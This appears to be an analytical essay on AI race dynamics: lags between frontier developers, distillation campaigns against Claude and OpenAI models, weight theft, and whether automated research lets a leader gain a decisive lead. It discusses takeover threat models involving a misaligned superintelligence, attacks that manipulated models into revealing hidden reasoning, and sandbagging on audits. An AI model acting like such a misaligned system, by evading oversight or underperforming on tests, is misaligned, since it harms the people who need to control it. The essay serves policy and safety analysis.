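The case for a small correction is that all the leading developers hold models back. The four companies in METR's pilot all had internal models to share. If Anthropic holds a model for three and a half months and OpenAI holds its equivalent for three, the correction is only two weeks. The difference in holding times could also favor either company, so the true lags between American developers are less certain than the public ones, but there is no reason to expect them to be longer on average.

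A follower that releases its models immediately gets no such offset. The Chinese developers of open-weight models probably come closest to this, because a developer already behind the frontier gains little by holding back a model that falls further behind every month. The fairest estimate of the public lag for the leading Chinese models of early 2026 was six to eight months. Adding Anthropic's 3.5 months and subtracting up to one month for the follower gives a true lag of 8.5 to 11.5 months.

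That is probably near the upper end of the plausible range, because Mythos Preview was an exceptional case. If the leader held its model for a more ordinary one or two months, the correction would be at most two months. Amodei's estimate is similar. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He knows what Anthropic has in house, but he does not specify whether he is comparing internal or public models.

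The follower's holding time is the least certain part of this calculation because outsiders know little about what Chinese companies have in house. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information about this.

The correction might also grow with the lead. Buck expects a company to feel less pressure to release its models if it is confident that it is well ahead, for example because its AI is speeding up its research. It might then sell older or weaker models and keep the best for its own research. Public scores would become less informative just as the lead became dangerous, and trailing companies would have less to distill.

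### Which reports would show the gap

To calculate the true lag, an outsider would need to know when each developer started using its best internal model and how that model scores on a common scale. No current law requires developers to publish either fact.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state every three months on the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require them to publish safety frameworks that cover such models. IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident.

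Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can substantially speed up AI research. Both would give the government earlier warning, but a summary of risks or incidents might not include a capability score.

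Other proposals come closer to measuring the gap:

- IFP recommends that companies publish the differences in benchmark performance between their internal and public models. This would show the gap directly, but IFP wants it to be voluntary.
- The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to test internal models on something like the ECI, including some private benchmarks. The auditors would also check whether a company had trained its model to do badly on the tests.
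- Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project. It would at least create a record of the dates.

Rules that apply only to release could make the problem worse. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. On its own, such a power would keep models unreleased for longer without restricting their internal use. Amodei's November proposal also covers internal training and use.

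The measured gap also depends on how often developers report. In Gan's model, the leader crosses the second half of the scale from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI in three months. A developer that reported once a quarter could file one report before that stretch and the next after it.

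## How do followers catch up, and what would stop them?

The leading Chinese developers stay within about a year of the frontier with far fewer chips than their American rivals, partly because a follower does not have to discover everything for itself. It can train its model on the leader's outputs, read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, rediscover its methods or steal its files. The leader can block some of these routes more easily than others, and a follower that has all the leader's ideas still needs chips to use them.

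### Distillation, step by step

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A follower that wants to distill a competitor's model has to work from the outside:

1. It sends the stronger model, the teacher, many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing software.
2. It saves the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning steps that the teacher wrote before answering.
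3. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token (a short piece of text) at a time.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a setting in which the follower sees only the teacher model's text, not the model's parameters or the probabilities it assigned to words it didn't output. A developer distilling its own model has all of this information.

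A student trained only by imitation rarely surpasses its teacher. Step 3 rewards the student for producing the teacher's text, mistakes included, so even perfect imitation would only match the teacher. The student usually does worse than that, because it is smaller or because the prompts covered only part of what the teacher can do.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. But it works badly on a student that almost never succeeds, because there is almost nothing to reward. Distillation helps by getting the student to succeed some of the time. From there, the follower has to run reinforcement learning as the leader does, and it needs its own chips for that.

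In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its first major reasoning model, DeepSeek compared imitation with reinforcement learning as ways to train a smaller model. Imitation worked much better, but the smaller model still didn't match R1. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a hard high-school mathematics competition. A model about a twentieth of its size solved 72.6 percent after learning to imitate R1, but only 47 percent after reinforcement learning alone.

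### How much of the gap distillation closes

The natural measure is the share of the original gap that the student makes up:

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applies this to a very small model that learned to summarize text. Distillation closed 92 percent of the gap in getting summaries to the right length, but only 12 percent of the gap in keeping them faithful to the source.

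Difficulty also matters. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used a student model with three billion parameters to compare several kinds of training data on two mathematics tests.

| What the student learned from | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
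| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

If the teachers scored close to 100 percent on both tests, as current frontier models usually do, learning from their reasoning closed a little over half of the gap on the easy problems and 11 to 15 percent of it on the hard ones. On the hard problems, the reasoning raised scores by at most five points more than the bare answers did.

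On narrow tasks, a student model can nearly match its teacher. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five frontier models into a teacher that predicted which parts of a document readers would pay attention to. A student with eight billion parameters kept 90 percent of the teacher's advantage over a simple baseline and did as well as the best of the five models alone. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), students slightly outperformed their teachers at assigning diagnostic codes to medical records, but those teachers were trained under privacy protections that made them worse at the task.

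*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that much stronger teachers generally produced better students, even when the student was too small to absorb everything. But on a few logic tasks, distillation barely helped whichever teacher was used, and some students ended up worse than before.

All of these students were tiny by the standards of a frontier developer, so the percentages are weak evidence of what Moonshot or Alibaba could achieve. An Anthropic experiment is better evidence. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language report, reports that a student that learned from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. A student that saw only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The difference shows the value of the hidden reasoning,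 but the share of the gap that either student closed can't be calculated without the student's starting score.

DeepSeek researchers reportedly forecast a nine-month lag without distillation, which is still the best estimate expressed in months. It implies that distillation shortens the lag by three to six months.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread their requests over large networks of accounts. Besides collecting answers to imitate, they used some prompts to make Claude produce tasks for reinforcement learning,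 and DeepSeek also had it grade other answers.

In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). By September the numbers were much larger. The figures below are Anthropic's, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), and the daily averages are calculated from them. Zhipu is another name for Z.AI.

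| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into its smaller models. In July 2026 it was making more exchanges than that with Claude every day. (An exchange may be only one step of a longer task, so this comparison is rough.)

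Distillers also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege in a joint advisory that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, data from one company's new model went into training a competitor's model in under two months. This seems to have been unusual, because only one of the distillation cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The others used weaker Claude models.

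OpenAI has made similar accusations. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, 2026, describes an effort that began in early July to extract the reasoning that its models keep hidden from users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking into any database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

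The accusers have their own interests at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead against Chinese competitors. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on AI chips, and Fudan University (2026) observes in a memo that Anthropic's February announcement also served as an argument for them. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Anthropic can count the requests it receives, so its totals are probably about right. Outsiders have a harder time checking which company was behind the requests, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

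### How much of China's progress does this explain?

The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so DeepSeek cannot have used GPT-5 to train R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

The researcher Kyle Chan took the opposite view in testimony to Congress that Brookings published. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations that American researchers recognize. DeepSeek's sparse attention, for example, reduces the memory and computation a model needs to process text. A follower could learn little about a design like this from a model's answers.

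The timing also suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives approximate readings from an ECI chart. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024, so most of the catching up happened before the campaigns they describe, and the gap grew again while those campaigns continued. This is weak evidence, because Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone disclosing it, and the gap might have grown faster without the later campaigns. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores cannot separate homegrown progress from gains due to distillation.

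A contribution of a few months fits all of this better than either extreme. That is large relative to a total lag of six to eight months, but it does not mean Chinese developers would be helpless without it.

### Can developers shut distillation off?

Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defenses cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

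Cutting the data that followers collect from a leading model by 99 percent reduces its value by less than 99 percent. Anthropic's student model did fairly well with summaries alone, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that further reinforcement learning can make up for much of what a defense withholds.

Defending also costs money, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. One company's defenses are also of limited use if a follower can switch to the best model that another company leaves poorly protected, so a leader with several near-peers cannot stop distillation alone.

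The defenses against distillation show some sign of working, since Z.AI reportedly missed a target date for its next model partly because of them. But they are only a few months old, and no Chinese developer has yet had to go a full release cycle without distillation.

### Papers, people and rediscovery

Published research gives a follower the method instead of the results, so it can apply the method to any future model. For example, Z.AI adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention design after DeepSeek published it. Both companies are followers, though, and American developers could read the same paper. Publication probably helps followers catch up with the leader less than it once did because, as Brookings notes, American companies now share fewer of their best findings. Chinese companies still publish detailed technical reports alongside their open-weight models, although Anthropic's *2028* (2026)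 says they seem to be starting to keep their best models private. If the leader publishes nothing and followers publish a lot, more ideas flow to the leader than from it.

Staff who change jobs bring knowledge that published papers leave out. A researcher cannot remember a model's parameters, but she may remember which three of a hundred ideas worked, so her new employer does not have to test the other 97. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now alternate in first place. In the summer of 2025, after a disappointing release, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for very large sums, and by May 2026 its best model was less than four months behind the frontier. Meta also had an enormous supply of chips, so how much the new staff contributed is unclear. Knowledge probably spreads through hiring more easily among American companies than between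 the United States and China.

A follower can also discover a leader's method independently. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a reasoning model and explained how they had trained it with reinforcement learning. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent without any worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The underlying model could have learned from text written by American models during its earlier training, so the discovery may not have been fully independent.

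Both companies knew where to look, though, because OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning made a model much better at reasoning, and that letting it think for longer helped further. A leader that stayed silent about its successes would deny followers this clue as well as the details.

### Stealing methods and stealing weights

Theft of algorithms means taking the code, experimental results and designs that a developer uses to build models. In 2024, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers over about a year, while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

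Weight theft means taking a model's trained parameters. The thief doesn't need the teacher to answer millions of prompts, and gets the whole model at once, including abilities the developer has never offered to customers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection.

In the best-known leak of model weights, Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. Frontier developers guard their weights much more closely, but RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 distinct ways to attack them and judged that no developer could yet withstand a determined attempt to steal them by the most capable states.

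A follower that steals the leader's weights draws level with it that day, but still lacks the methods for building a better model. If the stolen model is good at AI research, the follower could use it to look for those methods. A follower that steals the methods instead must still train its own model, but it can use them in every model it trains afterward. Whether a stolen copy of a misaligned system would count as a rival to the original is a separate question.

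### Chips limit a follower that has the ideas

None of these channels provides computing power, which a developer needs to train models, test ideas, and run many copies of a finished model. A thief with the leader's weights but only a tenth of its chips could run about a tenth as many copies.

The United States has a large advantage here. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from some of these companies.

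Chinese chipmakers cannot yet fill the gap. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and Cambricon plans another 500,000, but these chips are considerably weaker than Nvidia's best. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing performance of Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese developers also use American chips, however. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which current export controls do not cover. One study cited by Anthropic estimates that the US would have about 11 times as much AI computing power as China if it tightened its controls.

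A rough calculation shows what this would mean for a follower that has all the leader's ideas. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power, better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every h months, and the follower's computing power doubles every d months. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after:

lag = log₂(R) / (1/h + 1/d)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated h at about eight months. With R at 11, and computing power doubling every six months as Gan assumes, the lag is 12 months. If the follower could get no more chips, the lag would be 28 months. Anthropic similarly forecasts that the US could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its export controls and cutting off distillation.

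Today's measured lag of six to eight months is shorter than the formula gives for an elevenfold disadvantage. Under the same assumptions, a seven-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of about fourfold. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation probably each account for part of the difference. Total computing power is also a poor guide to what a developer puts into one model, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. The estimate of eight months is uncertain, and it comes from a period that ended in 2023, before most of the progress in reasoning models.

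Anthropic argues that a lead in chips produces a lead in ideas, because more chips allow more experiments. Chinese developers' progress in efficiency is some evidence against this, since a shortage of chips gave them a strong reason to look for ways around it. But a shortage may lead researchers to methods that need less compute and still slow them down overall.

### Which channels survive secrecy

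A developer with a misaligned superintelligence might keep its best system for internal research. It could then stop releasing models, publish nothing and begin to make discoveries faster than people can pass them on. The table shows what would probably happen to each channel in that case.

| Channel | If the leader releases and publishes nothing | If discoveries also come very fast |
|---|---|---|
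| Distillation | Continues only on older models and other developers' models | Teaches skills the leader has left far behind |
| Published research | Continues among followers | Falls behind the leader's private research |
| Staff moves | Continue | Carry knowledge that is soon out of date |
| Rediscovery | Continues, with fewer clues | Depends on the follower's own AI and chips |
| Theft of methods | Continues | Has to be repeated or continuous |
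| Theft of weights | Continues | Still delivers a whole model, but one that soon falls behind |

If the leader stops releasing its models, distillation becomes harder more than any other way of catching up, because it requires access to those models. Followers could still distill whatever the second-best developer released, so the leader would protect only its advantage over that developer. If that developer is a month behind and keeps releasing its models, followers can continue to learn from models close to the frontier. They would have only old models to learn from if all the leading companies stopped releasing at once.

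Researchers who change jobs would spread knowledge more slowly relative to the pace of research, even if they moved as often as before. A researcher who needs three months to move and become productive brings knowledge that is three months old. If research at the leading company were ten times faster than today, the company would make as much progress in those three months as it now makes in 30. The researcher might also know less to begin with, because the staff may not understand why the latest methods work when AI systems do most of the research.

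Stealing weights is the most robust way to catch up, because how far and how fast it would move a follower forward hardly depends on how the leader made its discoveries. But timing would matter a great deal. In Gan's model, a thief who copied the leader's system halfway through takeoff and could not improve it would be half the scale behind three months later. Security could also tighten as the leader's AI got better at it, and a misaligned system guarding its own weights would have its own reasons to keep competitors from copying them.

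Rediscovery is the hardest channel to close because followers need nothing from the leader. It favors followers with similar staff, methods and chip supplies. In late 2026, those are the other leading American companies. A secretive leader could therefore pull away from Chinese developers, which would lose the ability to distill its models and have fewer chips for rediscovery, while another American company stayed within a few months of it.

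## Does automating AI research lengthen or shorten a lead?

Today's lags arose while people still did most AI research. To estimate how far ahead the first misaligned superintelligence would be, we also need to know whether a lag of a few months would grow or shrink once AI does that research.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the usual lag between competing projects with the length of takeoff. Many projects go through takeoff together if it lasts much longer than the lag, but if it is much shorter, the leader becomes superintelligent before anyone else has begun takeoff and has no near-peers. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next (p. 79), so a takeoff of days would leave the leader without near-peers, while a takeoff of decades would not.

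The likely case lies in between. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider a takeoff of days or less very unlikely, because a developer has a limited number of chips and currently needs about three months to train a new frontier model. Even a model with very aggressive assumptions produced a takeoff that lasted months. Today's lags between developers are about that long, so several could be in takeoff at once. But Bostrom points out that if progress accelerates, a project that starts slightly later may still have far less capable AI when the leader reaches superintelligence (p. 82).

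### Why one project might not pull away

Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubts that any single project would pull away. It would have to improve AI faster than everyone else in the world combined, and he sees no reason why it could. He told Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaker, that intelligence is probably fragmented, like an economy divided into industries, so an insight in one area would not immediately help in the others. For example, Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. Hanson would treat AI like ordinary software until given a specific reason not to. In a passage that Grace quotes, he recalled, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference".

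Events since then have partly supported Hanson. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, did make a huge difference, and a single model based on it can now write software, prove theorems and translate. But Google researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Hanson seems to have underestimated how widely one insight could apply, but to have been right that it would not give its discoverers a lasting lead.

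Christiano expects progress to be gradual because, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, anyone who can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. If he is right, a superintelligence would have many predecessors almost as good, and other developers would own some of them.

In his contribution to Grace's reading group, Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in a comment that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output, and that with a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

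Budgets have changed a lot since 2014. Four American technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. By Christiano's reckoning, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase.

Christiano also allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this unlikely, but he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress would produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast progress will be.

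### Two cars on a ramp

Christiano had predicted a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, accepted this prediction but argued that one AI project could still get far enough ahead to take over the world. He put the chance that a single project would be able to do so at more than 30 percent.

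He answered the objection that one project cannot outpace the world. If every project can use published ideas and also keeps some of its own secret, the leader has everything the rest of the world has published plus its own secret ideas. For example, if the world publishes 900 ideas a year, the leader keeps 50 secret and the runner-up keeps 40 secret, then the leader gains 10 ideas on the runner-up every year while producing only about 5 percent of all new ideas.

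Kokotajlo also expected hoards of discoveries to last. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not become ten times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. A leading company could also afford not to sell its discoveries, since DeepMind's parent company had paid for years of losses. So he thought a leader could keep its lead as progress sped up, and each month of that lead would be worth increasingly more.

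In January 2021 he retracted the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a project has to hoard ten times as many ideas to stay a year ahead.

He illustrates this with two identical cars that accelerate up the same highway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, if every project hoards all its ideas, the leader's advantage grows when measured in ideas but stays fixed when measured in time.

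For AI developers, the distance between the cars corresponds to the capability gap, and the three seconds to the calendar lag. If the lag is three months and both developers have been progressing at ten times today's pace, the follower trails by 3 × 10 = 30 months of progress at today's pace, which is roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Automating AI research can shorten a lead in time if most ideas are public. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that finds 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. Those public discoveries cause most of the acceleration, and they speed up the leader and its rival equally. The leader's advantage in progress grows slightly, but the time its rival needs to reach the same point shrinks dramatically.

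The table applies this reasoning to two developers that start three months apart, when research has become ten times as fast. It uses Kokotajlo's assumption that a project finds new ideas in proportion to those it already has.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that are public | Lag in time | Gap, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 30 |
| 50% | 29 days | 9.5 |
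| 70% | 18 days | 6 |
| 90% | 11 days | 3.8 |

Kokotajlo concluded that a leader responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to keep its lead, measured in time. But the capability gap grows in every row, even where the lag falls from three months to 11 days. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "Maybe" and said he suspected a better model would work that way. He also guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably still get far enough ahead.

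Whether automation lengthens or shortens a lead in AI therefore depends heavily on how much progress developers share. Leading American companies already publish fewer of their best findings than they once did. Automation would probably reduce the shared portion further, because AI systems working inside one company, on its own chips, would make discoveries that nobody outside hears about. People would leak secrets and change jobs no faster than before. Kokotajlo accepted that this would favor the leader more than in past periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect he had missed.

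### When a lead compounds

Holders of the dominance doctrine go further than Kokotajlo did. According to Amadori and colleagues, they believe that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, and at an accelerating rate, so even a small lead at that point becomes insurmountable. If chips or energy hold the leader back, its AI may find ways around that, for example by designing better chips.

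Amadori and colleagues collect several such statements from people in the industry. Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman systems. Dario Amodei wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

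As AI speeds up research, the gap can grow even if the leader has no special advantage, just as two identical cars draw apart when one starts accelerating before the other. Concluding that nobody can catch up requires much stronger assumptions. In three months, a follower three months behind will have AI as good as the leader's is now. If the follower has the same chips and equally good staff, that AI will speed up its research as much as it sped up the leader's.

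The lag itself grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to get from one level of capability to another. A follower with fewer chips starts three months later and works at 80 percent of the leader's speed, so it needs 15 months and finishes six months behind. If it saves three of those months by stealing methods or distilling the leader's models, the lag stays at three months, and if it saves more, the lag shrinks.

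A lead in time thus compounds only if the leader gains more from its own AI than followers gain from diffusion. A leader that sells its best AI to everyone helps its competitors do research, which makes compounding less likely. It can avoid this by keeping the AI for internal use, but then it gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips. Kokotajlo's *Review* lists other ways a lead can reinforce itself: the leader attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users, and can lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to compete.

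Followers could also pool what they know. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form because AI research depends so much on rare, talented people talking face to face. That reason would weaken once AI did the research, since two companies could share a model's weights much more easily than they could share a research team. They would still have to trust each other enough to share the weights.

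The pitch deck's prediction has not come true so far. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still competing at the frontier, and an open-weight model from Moonshot was about three months behind on one index. The prediction could still prove right, because it was about later cycles. But the deck was written to raise money, and the claim that nobody will be able to catch up appeals to investors.

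### Will progress keep accelerating?

The faster research becomes, the larger the capability gap that a fixed time lag represents. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI software also improves the research workforce. If developers learn to run the same AI researcher on half the computing power, they can run twice as many copies on the chips they already have. The extra researchers should find the next improvement sooner, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, and large numbers of researchers often duplicate each other's work.

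A quantity called r, the returns to research effort, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times that software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Chan and colleagues express this as an equation for software quality A:

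dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates in all three. But the 90 percent intervals were wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values at which progress would slow down.

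Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to see how fast progress could become. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so AI advances as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

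We can use the same numbers to see what happens to a follower that retraces the leader's path three months later. At the start, the leader is ahead by two thirds of a doubling, so its software is about 1.6 times as efficient. After 17 months, the most recent three months contain nearly four doublings, and the leader's software is about 14 times as efficient. (This gap equals 17 months of progress at today's pace. It is less than the 30 months in the earlier example because research becomes ten times as fast only near the end.)

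Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations to take account of the uncertainty. Their starting point is AI good enough to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They held the number of chips constant and varied three things:

- The new AI immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.
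- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches fundamental limits.

The results were as follows.

| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

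If three years of progress happen in one year, a three-month lag during that year equals, on average, nine months of progress at the recent rate. If ten years of progress happen in one, the same lag equals two and a half years. By this estimate, a year at ten times the recent rate is possible but unlikely.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the exact figures. Their guess about the limits of software is especially uncertain. They also assume that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe. But they hold the number of chips constant, so their estimates of speed are too low if developers keep installing more.

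Even if r is below 1, the gap would grow at first. At the median, the leader's software progress speeds up eightfold as soon as it has automated researchers. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software, progress as a whole becomes four times as fast. A follower that gets its own automated researchers three months later has fallen behind by a year of progress at the old pace. After that, the leader slows down before the follower does, so the capability gap narrows again even if the lag stays at three months.

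### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a developer could have a million excellent researchers and still have to wait for experiments. How much this would limit progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quantifies the objection with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and when ρ is below zero, neither can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

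When thinking and experiments have equal weight, this maximum is 2^(−1/ρ), so we can work out what it would mean for a three-month lag.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up | Software progress at today's pace that fits into three months |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times | 8 years |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 1 year |
| −1 | 2 times | 6 months |

The mildest bottleneck in the table would eventually stop progress from accelerating, but only after a three-month lag had become enormous. The other two would keep followers much closer. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strong the bottleneck is.

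In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data on research staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues interpret the findings to mean that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Some methods work well in small models and fail in large ones, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better researchers might learn to predict more.

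*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also includes a rough allowance for compute. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research output and labor for one third, r falls to a third of its previous value. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes an allowance for compute, but they also raised their estimate because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. The two pairs of researchers therefore differ mainly over the size of these adjustments.

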